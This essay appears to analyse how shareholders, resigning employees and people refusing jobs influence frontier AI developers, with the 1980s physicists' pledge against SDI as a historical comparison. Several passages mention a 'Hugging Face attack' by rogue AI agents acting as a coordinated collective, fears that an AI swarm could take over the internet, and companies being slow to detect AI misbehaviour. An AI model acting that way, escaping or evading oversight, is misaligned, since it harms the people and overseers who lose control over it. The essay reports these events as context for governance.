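| Amazon | Report on meeting emissions targets despite AI and data centres | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% in 2025, 12.2% in 2026 |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Report on human rights checks | 26.3% in 2025 |

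Proposals about who oversees AI received less support. Only 3.7% of votes at Alphabet supported making the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI, and a proposal at Amazon for an advisory council on AI and workers got almost no votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026 addressed loss of control, so these results don't show how investors would vote on the danger that most worries safety-minded outsiders.

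At Alphabet and Meta, the founders would win a vote even if every other shareholder opposed them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) calculates that a proposal opposed by Larry Page, Sergey Brin and other insiders would have received about 32% of the vote in June 2026 if every other shareholder had supported it. The insiders hold nearly all of a class of shares that carries ten votes each. That class makes up 6.9% of the company's shares but has 58.9% of the votes, and it accounted for 8.4 billion of the roughly 12.4 billion votes cast at the meeting.

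A proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1% of the vote. If all the special shares were voted against it, about 96% of the other votes were in favour. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a similar majority of the votes, and the same kind of proposal received 26.5% there. Barchart (2026) reports that all ten shareholder proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting failed by wide margins.

On the same assumption, 38% of Alphabet's other votes supported the report on AI data. A similar proposal at Microsoft, which has no shares with extra votes, got 13.4%. Either Alphabet's outside shareholders are unusually worried or the estimate is too high. At both companies, most investors without extra votes opposed the proposal, so founders' control only partly explains the defeats.

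A proposal that loses a vote can still have some influence. In October 2025 Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance, which met once that year. The next spring, the company cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. Alphabet may have created the committee in the hope of preventing such demands, or it may have wanted one anyway.

Investors may soon lose shareholder proposals as a way to influence companies. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals of all kinds to American companies in 2026, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). That season the SEC largely stopped ruling on which proposals a company may leave out. Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. On 16 September, the SEC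 (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. Investors were still lobbying Congress against this on 1 December, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

Anthropic's listing in November let the public invest in another frontier developer, but there too the founders hold a majority of the general votes. The method Broccardo and colleagues recommend is therefore weakest at the companies where safety-minded investors would most like to use it.

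### Investors have votes, and most insiders don't

The comparison with activist investors fails here for most people who might join an AI company, because a shareholder's vote is property. Managers can't dismiss an investor who embarrasses them, the way OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and they have to count an investor's vote, whereas they can ignore an adviser's advice. An investor without special voting rights may lose every vote, but the margin is public. By contrast, outsiders learned only from a leak that OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed erotic chatbots.

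Goff, Hietala and Karsner could tell Exxon's managers that the largest shareholders had elected them and might do so again. The OpenAI Foundation's existing directors, by contrast, chose Christiano. If they outvote him, he has no shareholders to appeal to, only the attorneys general and the public. But he does not need to persuade BlackRock that caution is profitable, and his committee is not allowed to consider investors' profits when it decides on safety.

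Evidence about selling shares is also a poor guide to the effects of resigning or refusing a job. A buyer replaces the seller within seconds, and one shareholder's money is as good as another's. Replacing a leading alignment researcher can take much longer, so withdrawing scarce labour may hurt a company in a way that withdrawing capital does not.

People without shareholder votes can sometimes work with people who have them. Microsoft employees had warned since 2024 about how the Israeli military might be using the company's technology, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by investors who are campaigning on the issue. Microsoft dismissed four workers who had joined protests in 2025. But investors took up the same concern, and their proposal for a report on Microsoft's human rights checks won 26% of the vote in December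 2025. Investors holding more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the first time, have resubmitted the proposal for a vote on 8 December 2026.

Microsoft acted before the first vote. GeekWire reported that in September 2025 it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its services, after finding evidence that supported a *Guardian* article about the surveillance of Palestinian civilians.

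## What have public resignations achieved?

Employees who lose an argument inside a company and hold too few shares to influence a vote can still resign and publicly explain why. This combines the two responses Hirschman described, leaving and objecting, but an employee can do it only once at each company. Its effect depends largely on what outsiders learn from it about a company they cannot inspect.

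### What a resignation tells outsiders

Anyone can post a warning, so a warning alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing when the speaker gives up a lot to make it, because people who didn't believe the warning would rarely do that. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers might prefer graduates even if a degree taught nothing useful. Able people find it easier to get a degree, so more of them get one.

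A resignation is informative to the extent that it would be unlikely if all were well. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a frontier developer is reckless. A particular senior researcher then resigns in protest and gives up a fortune. In this invented example, the chance of that happening in a given year is 10% at a reckless company and 2% at a careful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

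odds after = odds before × (chance of the resignation if reckless ÷ chance if careful)

The legislator's initial odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 1.25, or a probability of about 56%. If a rival had offered the researcher the same pay, more people in that position would leave with a complaint for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a quarrel with a manager. With chances of 15% and 10%, the same news would raise the legislator's estimate only from 20% to 27%.

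The number of people who could have resigned matters too. If a careful company has 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of quitting in protest during a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. At a reckless company of the same size, where each has a 0.5% chance, it is 99%. A legislator who thought there was a 20% chance that a company was reckless, and who hears only that somebody has quit, should therefore raise that estimate to about 28%.

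A year without a single protest would be much stronger evidence. On the same figures, it should lower the legislator's estimate to below 1%. This treats the researchers' decisions as independent, which they are not, so the real change should be smaller. The inference also works only if people who leave are free to talk. If a company makes all of them promise not to criticise it, outsiders will hear nothing whether it is careful or reckless. OpenAI had such an arrangement until 2024.

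### The agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep its existence secret. He refused, although he stood to lose equity he had already earned. *The New York Times* put its value at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

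OpenAI's power over former staff came from documents that few of them would have studied when they took the job. Part of their pay was in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The documents let the company cancel even vested units if a leaver did not sign a general release within 60 days, and the release included the promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI could also exclude people from the occasional sales where they could turn their units into cash. Some leavers had only a week to decide whether to sign.

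Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal on an internet forum, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in *Vox*. The next day, Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

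Kokotajlo's sacrifice was still a costly signal, because he had every reason to think the money was gone when he made it. Several things made it unusually easy for him to win. The documents proved what OpenAI had done, and dropping the terms cost the company almost nothing. Current employees also had their own savings at stake, so Altman risked a quarrel with the whole staff if he defended the clause. Kokotajlo also had help from Piper and the people who gave her documents. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI that same week, which had already led reporters to ask why so few people who left the company ever explained their departures.

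The reversal let later leavers criticize the company with less risk to their equity, though it did not delay a model or improve a safeguard. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and let staff raise concerns about risk. Jacob Coxon still held equity in OpenAI when he attacked the company in 2026. Under the old terms he might have had to choose between keeping his equity and speaking out.

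### The record so far

Kokotajlo's is the only well-known safety departure that clearly made a frontier developer change a rule. The table sets it beside six others.

| Person and role | Money given up | Specific demand | Audience | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, senior researcher, Google, May 2023 | None known | None at first | Newspaper readers, then governments | Wide publicity |
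| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI, April 2024 | Risked about $1.7 million, kept it | Freedom to criticise | A forum, then the press | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms |
| Jan Leike, joint head of Superalignment, OpenAI, May 2024 | Not public | Put safety before products | Colleagues and the public, on X | Possibly the Safety and Security Committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic, February 2026 | Not public | None | The public, on X | None known |
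| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist, OpenAI, February 2026 | Not public | No advertising built on users' chats | Newspaper readers | None known |
| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI, August 2026 | Not public | None known | Newspaper readers | None known |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic, September 2026 | Four months' progress towards unvested stock | That researchers "call for different conditions" | The public, on X, then politicians | Political attention; possibly earlier calls for a slowdown |

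Leike's departure may have achieved more than he gets credit for. On 17 May 2024 he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. Altman sat on it until that September. If Leike's post led to the committee, it did more for safety than anything else in the table. But OpenAI never credited Leike, and it had another reason to set up a committee, since it announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

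Sharma and Hitzig resigned within days of each other. Sharma said the "world is in peril" from several connected crises and that he planned to study poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes him on how hard it was at Anthropic to "truly let our values govern our actions". He did not name a specific decision that outsiders could object to. That week, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* criticized employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then vanish.

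Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and advertisers could use that record to manipulate them. She also thought the revenue would tempt OpenAI to break its own rules. There is no sign that her essay changed the company's plans, so a clear complaint is not enough when the company has a lot of money at stake. Kokotajlo's complaint was just as clear, but OpenAI could satisfy it at no financial cost.

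Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave the company. But people leave senior jobs for many reasons, and a series of departures is evidence of a safety problem only to the extent that those leaving say so or are leaving much faster than their counterparts elsewhere.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he quit, two months before any of his stock would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. How much he gave up is not public, but Nolan reported that Anthropic was heading for a listing that might value it at close to $2 trillion. He had less to lose than someone who had been there for years, and he kept his OpenAI equity. Still, he could easily have waited two months, as most people would have.

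Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, but X counts every display of a post as a view, so fewer people than that saw it. Sharma's letter had about 1 million views in its first 48 hours, although Sharma was a more senior member of the same company's safety staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, explains the difference mainly by timing. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one survey opposed building them quickly. The Hugging Face attack had also given people a concrete example of AI systems out of control. Three of Coxon's colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, also publicly backed him.

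Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often too. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton. What he gave up suggests he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the future of AI.

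Politicians responded faster than they had to any earlier departure. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had fought state regulation of AI, called the risk "scary as hell". The day after the post, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was inviting senators of both parties to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

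Some of these people had already been working on the subject, and the attention did not lead to a law. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting Cruz and two other senators behind a bill on safety testing. That seems too generous, because two days later Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, still described committee talks that might advance. In early December the news site Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had passed.

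Part of the credit also belongs to Hubinger, who did not resign and still ran alignment science at Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the lawmakers' alarm to warnings from Coxon, who had left, and Hubinger. A former employee's accusation is easy to dismiss as a grievance until a current employee confirms it, but Hubinger might never have spoken up that week without Coxon's post to reply to, so nobody can neatly separate their effects.

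### Testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified at a hearing of all 51 members of the New York City Council. He came voluntarily, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

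Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Turner's account bears on whether an employee should object internally before leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Turner had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, 25 pages of suggested safeguards for the deal. By Turner's account, Google signed before its senior policy staff had finished considering the safeguards. He left and published an essay about it in July.

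The council was considering 10 bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, which would reduce the personal sacrifice of speaking out. On the signalling model, this would make whistleblowers less convincing, because they would stand to gain from their accusations. But it would probably bring out more documents, which are convincing whoever supplies them. Other bills would require third-party validation of some systems before companies could deploy them in the city. A city has little power over training that happens elsewhere, so even if the council passed all 10 bills, they would affect frontier developers less than a federal law would.

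### The missing remedy

Critics of Coxon mainly objected that he frightened people without telling them what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that Coxon had proposed no legislation, named no project that should stop and published no internal evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, since he had revealed nothing about either company that the public didn't know.

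Krietzberg is right about that, but it follows from what Coxon was claiming. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He argued that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to do so, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. No leaked email could prove either claim. The summer's incidents were already public, and the companies' own staff agreed about the danger. Forlini herself thought a post with so little detail might make it easier for other researchers to say they were uncomfortable.

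The lack of a specific remedy did have a drawback. Coxon called for action without saying what it should be, and four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the company Coxon had just left, proposed a plan. Amodei's proposals may be good, but someone who wants restraint on terms the companies would not choose should probably publish those terms the day they resign, when the audience is largest.

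### From the Hugging Face attack to the slowdown calls

Amodei's call came so soon after Coxon's post that many readers will have connected the two. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* and ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) both mention them together. A longer sequence makes the connection look weaker:

- In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.
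- In late July Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.
- On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model much more powerful than any it had released.
- At the start of September Anthropic disclosed its pause and promised to explain "in the coming weeks" how it would contribute to pacing.
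- On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development, and binding rules.
- On 8 September Coxon resigned.
- On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed with him within nine hours.
- On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

Both companies had therefore stopped some training before Coxon said anything. Anthropic's promise, which Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, is the best single piece of evidence about what would have happened without Coxon, because it shows that the company was already preparing a statement on pacing. Nolan also quotes a commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter, whose signatories had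 kept their jobs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Neither reason concerns Coxon, but this is weaker evidence than the promise because a chief executive would be unlikely to credit a man who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives.

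Coxon probably did influence how quickly the statement came and how many people joined it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, thought that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, 51 days before an election, and Coxon had done a lot to create that pressure. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause, but he had since stayed out of the industry's own calls to slow down, and he might not have endorsed a rival's essay in a quieter week.

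If Anthropic would have published its proposal by the middle of October anyway, the resignation brought it forward by about a month at most. He had more influence on all four leaders agreeing on one day, though how much more is a guess.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, although he gave safety work as the reason. A company short of cash would save money by training less. But the summer pauses came soon after security incidents, as one would expect if the incidents caused them, and finances alone would not explain that timing.

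The September calls did not commit anyone to slower training. Amodei's only immediate commitment for Anthropic was to give outside evaluators continuing access. He left limits on speed to coordination between companies and governments. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture. Later that month, President Trump signed an agreement setting out voluntary steps for the companies.

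### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic eventually slowed down alone, to a degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research would continue. He said no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as a first step towards the rules he wanted Congress to pass.

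Coxon deserves very little credit for this. Almost 12 weeks had passed, and other pressures had grown in that time. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), leading Democrats demanded new restrictions five days before the announcement, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier developers. Amodei had also publicly committed to pacing, and would have looked foolish if Anthropic had then done nothing. Coxon deserves credit for the delay only to the extent that he led Amodei to make that September commitment sooner or more firmly.

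The delay itself may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, modelled it in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay at one company does little to slow the field when that company's other research continues and its rivals don't stop. The benefit could be larger if other developers copy the delay or legislators require it.

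### What the leavers took with them

A resignation also removes someone from the company, and if that person was making it safer, the loss counts against whatever the publicity achieves. This loss was greatest in Leike's case. When he and Sutskever left, the Superalignment team lost the two people with the best chance of getting it the computing power OpenAI had promised, though even they had been failing to get it. Leike continued his work at Anthropic, so the field did not lose it.

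Anthropic lost the head of its safeguards research when Sharma left, but it had many other people who could do that work. Hitzig had joined OpenAI to help it anticipate the problems it would create, and her resignation removed an internal opponent of its advertising plan just as the plan went ahead. The effect of Bakalar's departure depends on how much influence she had and whether OpenAI replaces her with someone as senior. Outsiders can't judge either. Hinton had no responsibility for Google's safety decisions, so its models were probably no less safe without him, and he could say far more after leaving.

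Coxon's resignation harmed safety the least, because his job was to make models more capable. If it had any direct effect, it slowed Anthropic very slightly until the company replaced him. Anthropic did lose a worried person on a team where worry might be useful, but he had been there only four months, which is little time to gain influence. Safety therefore suffers least when the people who resign publicly are capability researchers who fear what they are building. When a safety researcher whose managers still listen resigns publicly, the publicity has to do more good than the work would have done.

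People who resign also lose access to inside information. Buck Shlegeris estimated that working inside a company gives about two and a half months of foresight, so most of what a leaver knows about unreleased models would be out of date within a few months. Kokotajlo had been outside OpenAI for two and a half years when he testified in New York. He cited the Hugging Face attack to show how poorly companies detect misbehaviour, telling the council that it "took days for OpenAI to find out". He could know this only because OpenAI and its outside investigators had described the attack, or because people still at the company had shared the information.

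## What does refusing to join achieve?

Turning down a post at a frontier developer doesn't remove anyone from a safety team, but it usually does little damage to the company. Refusing can still make sense if the job itself would do harm, or if the people refusing are numerous or respected enough for others to notice.

### The case against taking the job

Software engineers have asked Joe Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether they should work at a frontier developer, and he always says no. In June 2025 he argued that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on course to align it. In his view, safety researchers contribute to the problem too, because their employers use much of what they discover to improve the next product. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to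 develop and which was a breakthrough for selling chatbots. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important alignment research and would like more of it, other things being equal. But he thinks the companies put far more effort into making models powerful, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change the outcome.

He is just as doubtful about changing a company from inside. A newcomer would have to win an influential post, avoid absorbing the company's outlook (Holly Elmore's worry), push the company against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to have an effect. With independent, even chances at each step, the newcomer would have a one in 16 chance of managing all four. Those invented odds support Rogero's advice to any one engineer, but they are less discouraging for a group. If a company hired 32 such people, two would succeed on average.

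Some people take these jobs so they can raise the alarm when a catastrophe is near. Rogero expects companies to hide their most sensitive work from junior staff, so a recruit may never see the decisive evidence. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and so has a reason to wait for something worse. The danger may also grow without any single event that would convince a legislator, in which case the employee may wait until a warning is useless.

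Jacob Coxon's resignation only partly fits this, since he alarmed politicians without long service or secret evidence, though the Hugging Face attack was already public. Rogero was also writing about ordinary jobs, and his argument is much weaker against taking a seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members can vote on a release without first working their way up through the company.

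Remmelt Ellen objects to the safety staff themselves. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) argues that a visible safety effort helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can also move safety researchers to other work, leaving them to comply or quit. Ellen also doubts that the research can succeed while engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.

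The claim about recruitment could be tested fairly easily by asking capability researchers whether they would have joined a company with no safety team, but nobody seems to have done so. Ellen had also complained to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, about the AI company jobs it advertised. The charity removed one engineering post. A staff member replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, and pointed to guidance to take "an enormous amount of care". Ellen answered that people could apply straight from the advertisement without reading the guidance.

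### Small changes in a large risk

One of Rogero's readers thought his advice made sense only if the companies were almost certain to fail. If they have a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, the reader argued, a researcher who raised it to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. About 8 billion people are alive, and all of them are at stake, so an increase of a hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average.

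The same multiplication applies to any harm the researcher does. Another reader asked about people working on alignment outside the companies, who would have less time if the new recruit made Anthropic faster. Suppose those outsiders would have an 80% chance of success if they had long enough, that success by either group would be enough, and that the two groups' chances are independent.

- The researcher's 0.01 points help only if the outsiders fail, which happens 20% of the time. The gain is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points.
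- A fall of 0.0025 points in the outsiders' chance matters only if the company fails, which happens 80% of the time. The loss is 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 points.

So a setback to the outsiders a quarter the size of the researcher's contribution would cancel the gain. But 80% is a very generous estimate of the outsiders' chance. If their chance is 10%, the researcher's gain rises to 0.009 points, and cancelling it would take a setback of about 0.011 points.

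The two readers traced their disagreement to different expectations of alignment research. One thought it would look like ordinary work on large models, which would be a reason to take the job. The other thought the companies were only pretending to try and would obstruct anyone whose findings threatened profits. Another participant pointed out that outside discoveries are wasted unless a company employs people who can apply them. Rogero replied that if outsiders ever worked out a reliable method, the company's existing engineers could probably use it.

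### What one refusal costs a company

Replaceability affects both the harm and the good a person would do in a job. Suppose an engineer's work would be worth $5 million a year to a frontier developer, and the engineer would also get four safety problems fixed that colleagues would have missed. The table shows what happens in a year if the engineer refuses the job. All the figures are invented.

| What the company does instead | Work it loses | Fixes lost | Fixes lost per $1 million of work lost |
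|---|---|---|---|
| Hires someone 95% as good and just as concerned about safety | $250,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hires someone 95% as good who would get only one problem fixed | $250,000 | 3 | 12 |
| Leaves the post empty | $5 million | 4 | 0.8 |

The last column gives the break-even point. If $1 million of the company's work does as much harm as two fixes prevent, the engineer should refuse when the substitute is similar or the post would stay empty, and accept when the substitute cares less about safety.

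If a similar person would take the job instead, the decision is 20 times less important than if the post would stay empty, but the better choice is the same. So "somebody else would do it anyway" is a poor reason to take a harmful job or to refuse a useful one. The better choice changes when the substitute would do a different proportion of good to harm than the candidate. A commenter on Ellen's post assumed that the substitute would be less skilled and less motivated towards safety. That is more plausible at a company with few safety-minded applicants than at Anthropic, which attracts many.

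The commenter went further and defended taking capability jobs, arguing that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so each worried engineer makes the whole company slightly more worried. The commenter also argued that managers find it harder to dismiss a warning from an engineer than one from the safety team. The example of Coxon, who trained models, gives some support to the second argument.

Substitutes also have to come from somewhere. If one leaves a rival developer, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, and so on until somebody enters the industry or a post stays empty. In a simple model of the labour market:

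fall in the industry's workforce per refusal = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

Here *d* is the number of jobs that companies would cut if pay rose by a given amount, and *s* is the number of extra people the same rise would attract. If they are equal, each refusal removes half a worker from the industry. If *s* is nine times *d*, as it might be for ordinary engineering jobs, each refusal removes a tenth of a worker. For work that hardly anyone else can do, *s* is close to zero and each refusal removes nearly a whole worker. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that companies consider a few researchers very hard to replace.

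### People who said no

The most consequential refusals on record came while OpenAI's directors were trying to replace Altman in November 2023. According to press reports at the time, they offered the job to Dario Amodei and raised the possibility of a merger with Anthropic, but he declined. Former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly declined too.

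These refusals weakened the directors who were trying to hold a chief executive to account. A different choice might not have saved the directors, since nearly all the staff wanted Altman back, but Amodei had worked at OpenAI and could have offered the staff a place in a functioning company. None of the three is known to have refused in protest over safety. Ilya Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles to the merger.

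In 2021 Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google in protest at its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former leaders of its AI ethics team. Google did not reinstate either of them. It could easily fund somebody else, just as it could have replaced the professor who declined a place on its advisory council in 2019.

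### The physicists' pledge

In the 1980s American physicists tried to make refusal more effective by refusing as a group. President Ronald Reagan had called in March 1983 for a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), set out to recruit university scientists. In the summer of 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, began collecting signatures from colleagues who promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. Many signed because they thought the shield could not work and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race.

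The organisers wanted to deny the programme legitimacy as well as researchers. Their pledge, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, warned that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers" could neutralise the endorsement implied by each application for funds. Vera Kistiakowsky of MIT predicted in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that if many academics accepted grants, officials would present this to Congress as strong university support. Christiano's statement that joining OpenAI's board was not an endorsement is the kind of disclaimer Mermin considered ineffective.

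Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. The following May the total reached 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to its *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). In October The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* (1986) put support at nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 top departments. Because the organisers published these proportions, a legislator could see that the signatories were more than a few malcontents, which a lone refusal cannot show.

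Signing the pledge to refuse SDI money was a sacrifice for some people. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a newspaper report from October 1985, quotes two Princeton academics who expected those who turned down the money to suffer, because military funding was growing while other funding was getting scarcer. A senior defence official had told the Senate that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims. But a physicist who would never have wanted SDI money gave up little by signing, and at Cornell the most likely applicants worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

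The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had plenty of applicants. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (1985) reports that academics had submitted close to 2,000 applications by August 1985. At Cornell, where the pledge began, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty showed some interest in contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that J. R. Shealy, an engineer there, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

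The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) did not depend heavily on universities. They received 2.3% of the $7.6 billion it spent between March 1983 and June 1986, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Iron Triangle*, and contractors and federal laboratories received nearly all the rest. If every academic in the country had refused to take part, the programme would have had to redirect about $175 million.

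### Did the pledge slow the programme?

SDI officials disagreed about whether the campaign to sign people up had any effect. In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office told Nadis (1988), a journalist writing for the activist magazine *Science for the People*, that it had had "absolutely no impact". But the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had said in 1986 that it was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of those scientists on his side. James Ionson, whose office was supposed to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, resorted to arguing that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

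Kogut had told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped to slow SDI's growth so that Congress had time to reconsider it. Budget figures from Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) make it possible to check whether growth slowed:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved by Congress | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 35% |

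The approved budget grew by 92% in the second year but by only 14% in the third, after thousands of scientists had signed. This slowdown is roughly what Kogut wanted. However, Congress was already cutting requests before the pledge existed, since fiscal 1985 began in October 1984. The budget also more than doubled over the whole period.

Other pressures could explain the later cuts. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought SDI was failing for technological, strategic, fiscal and mainly political reasons. In *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, Scribner emphasised studies by respected experts that had damaged the programme's technical credibility. Some congressional aides told Nadis that the boycott was the biggest thing so far in the debate over the programme, but another could not separate the boycott's effect from that of the "unrelenting stream" of scientific groups raising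 doubts.

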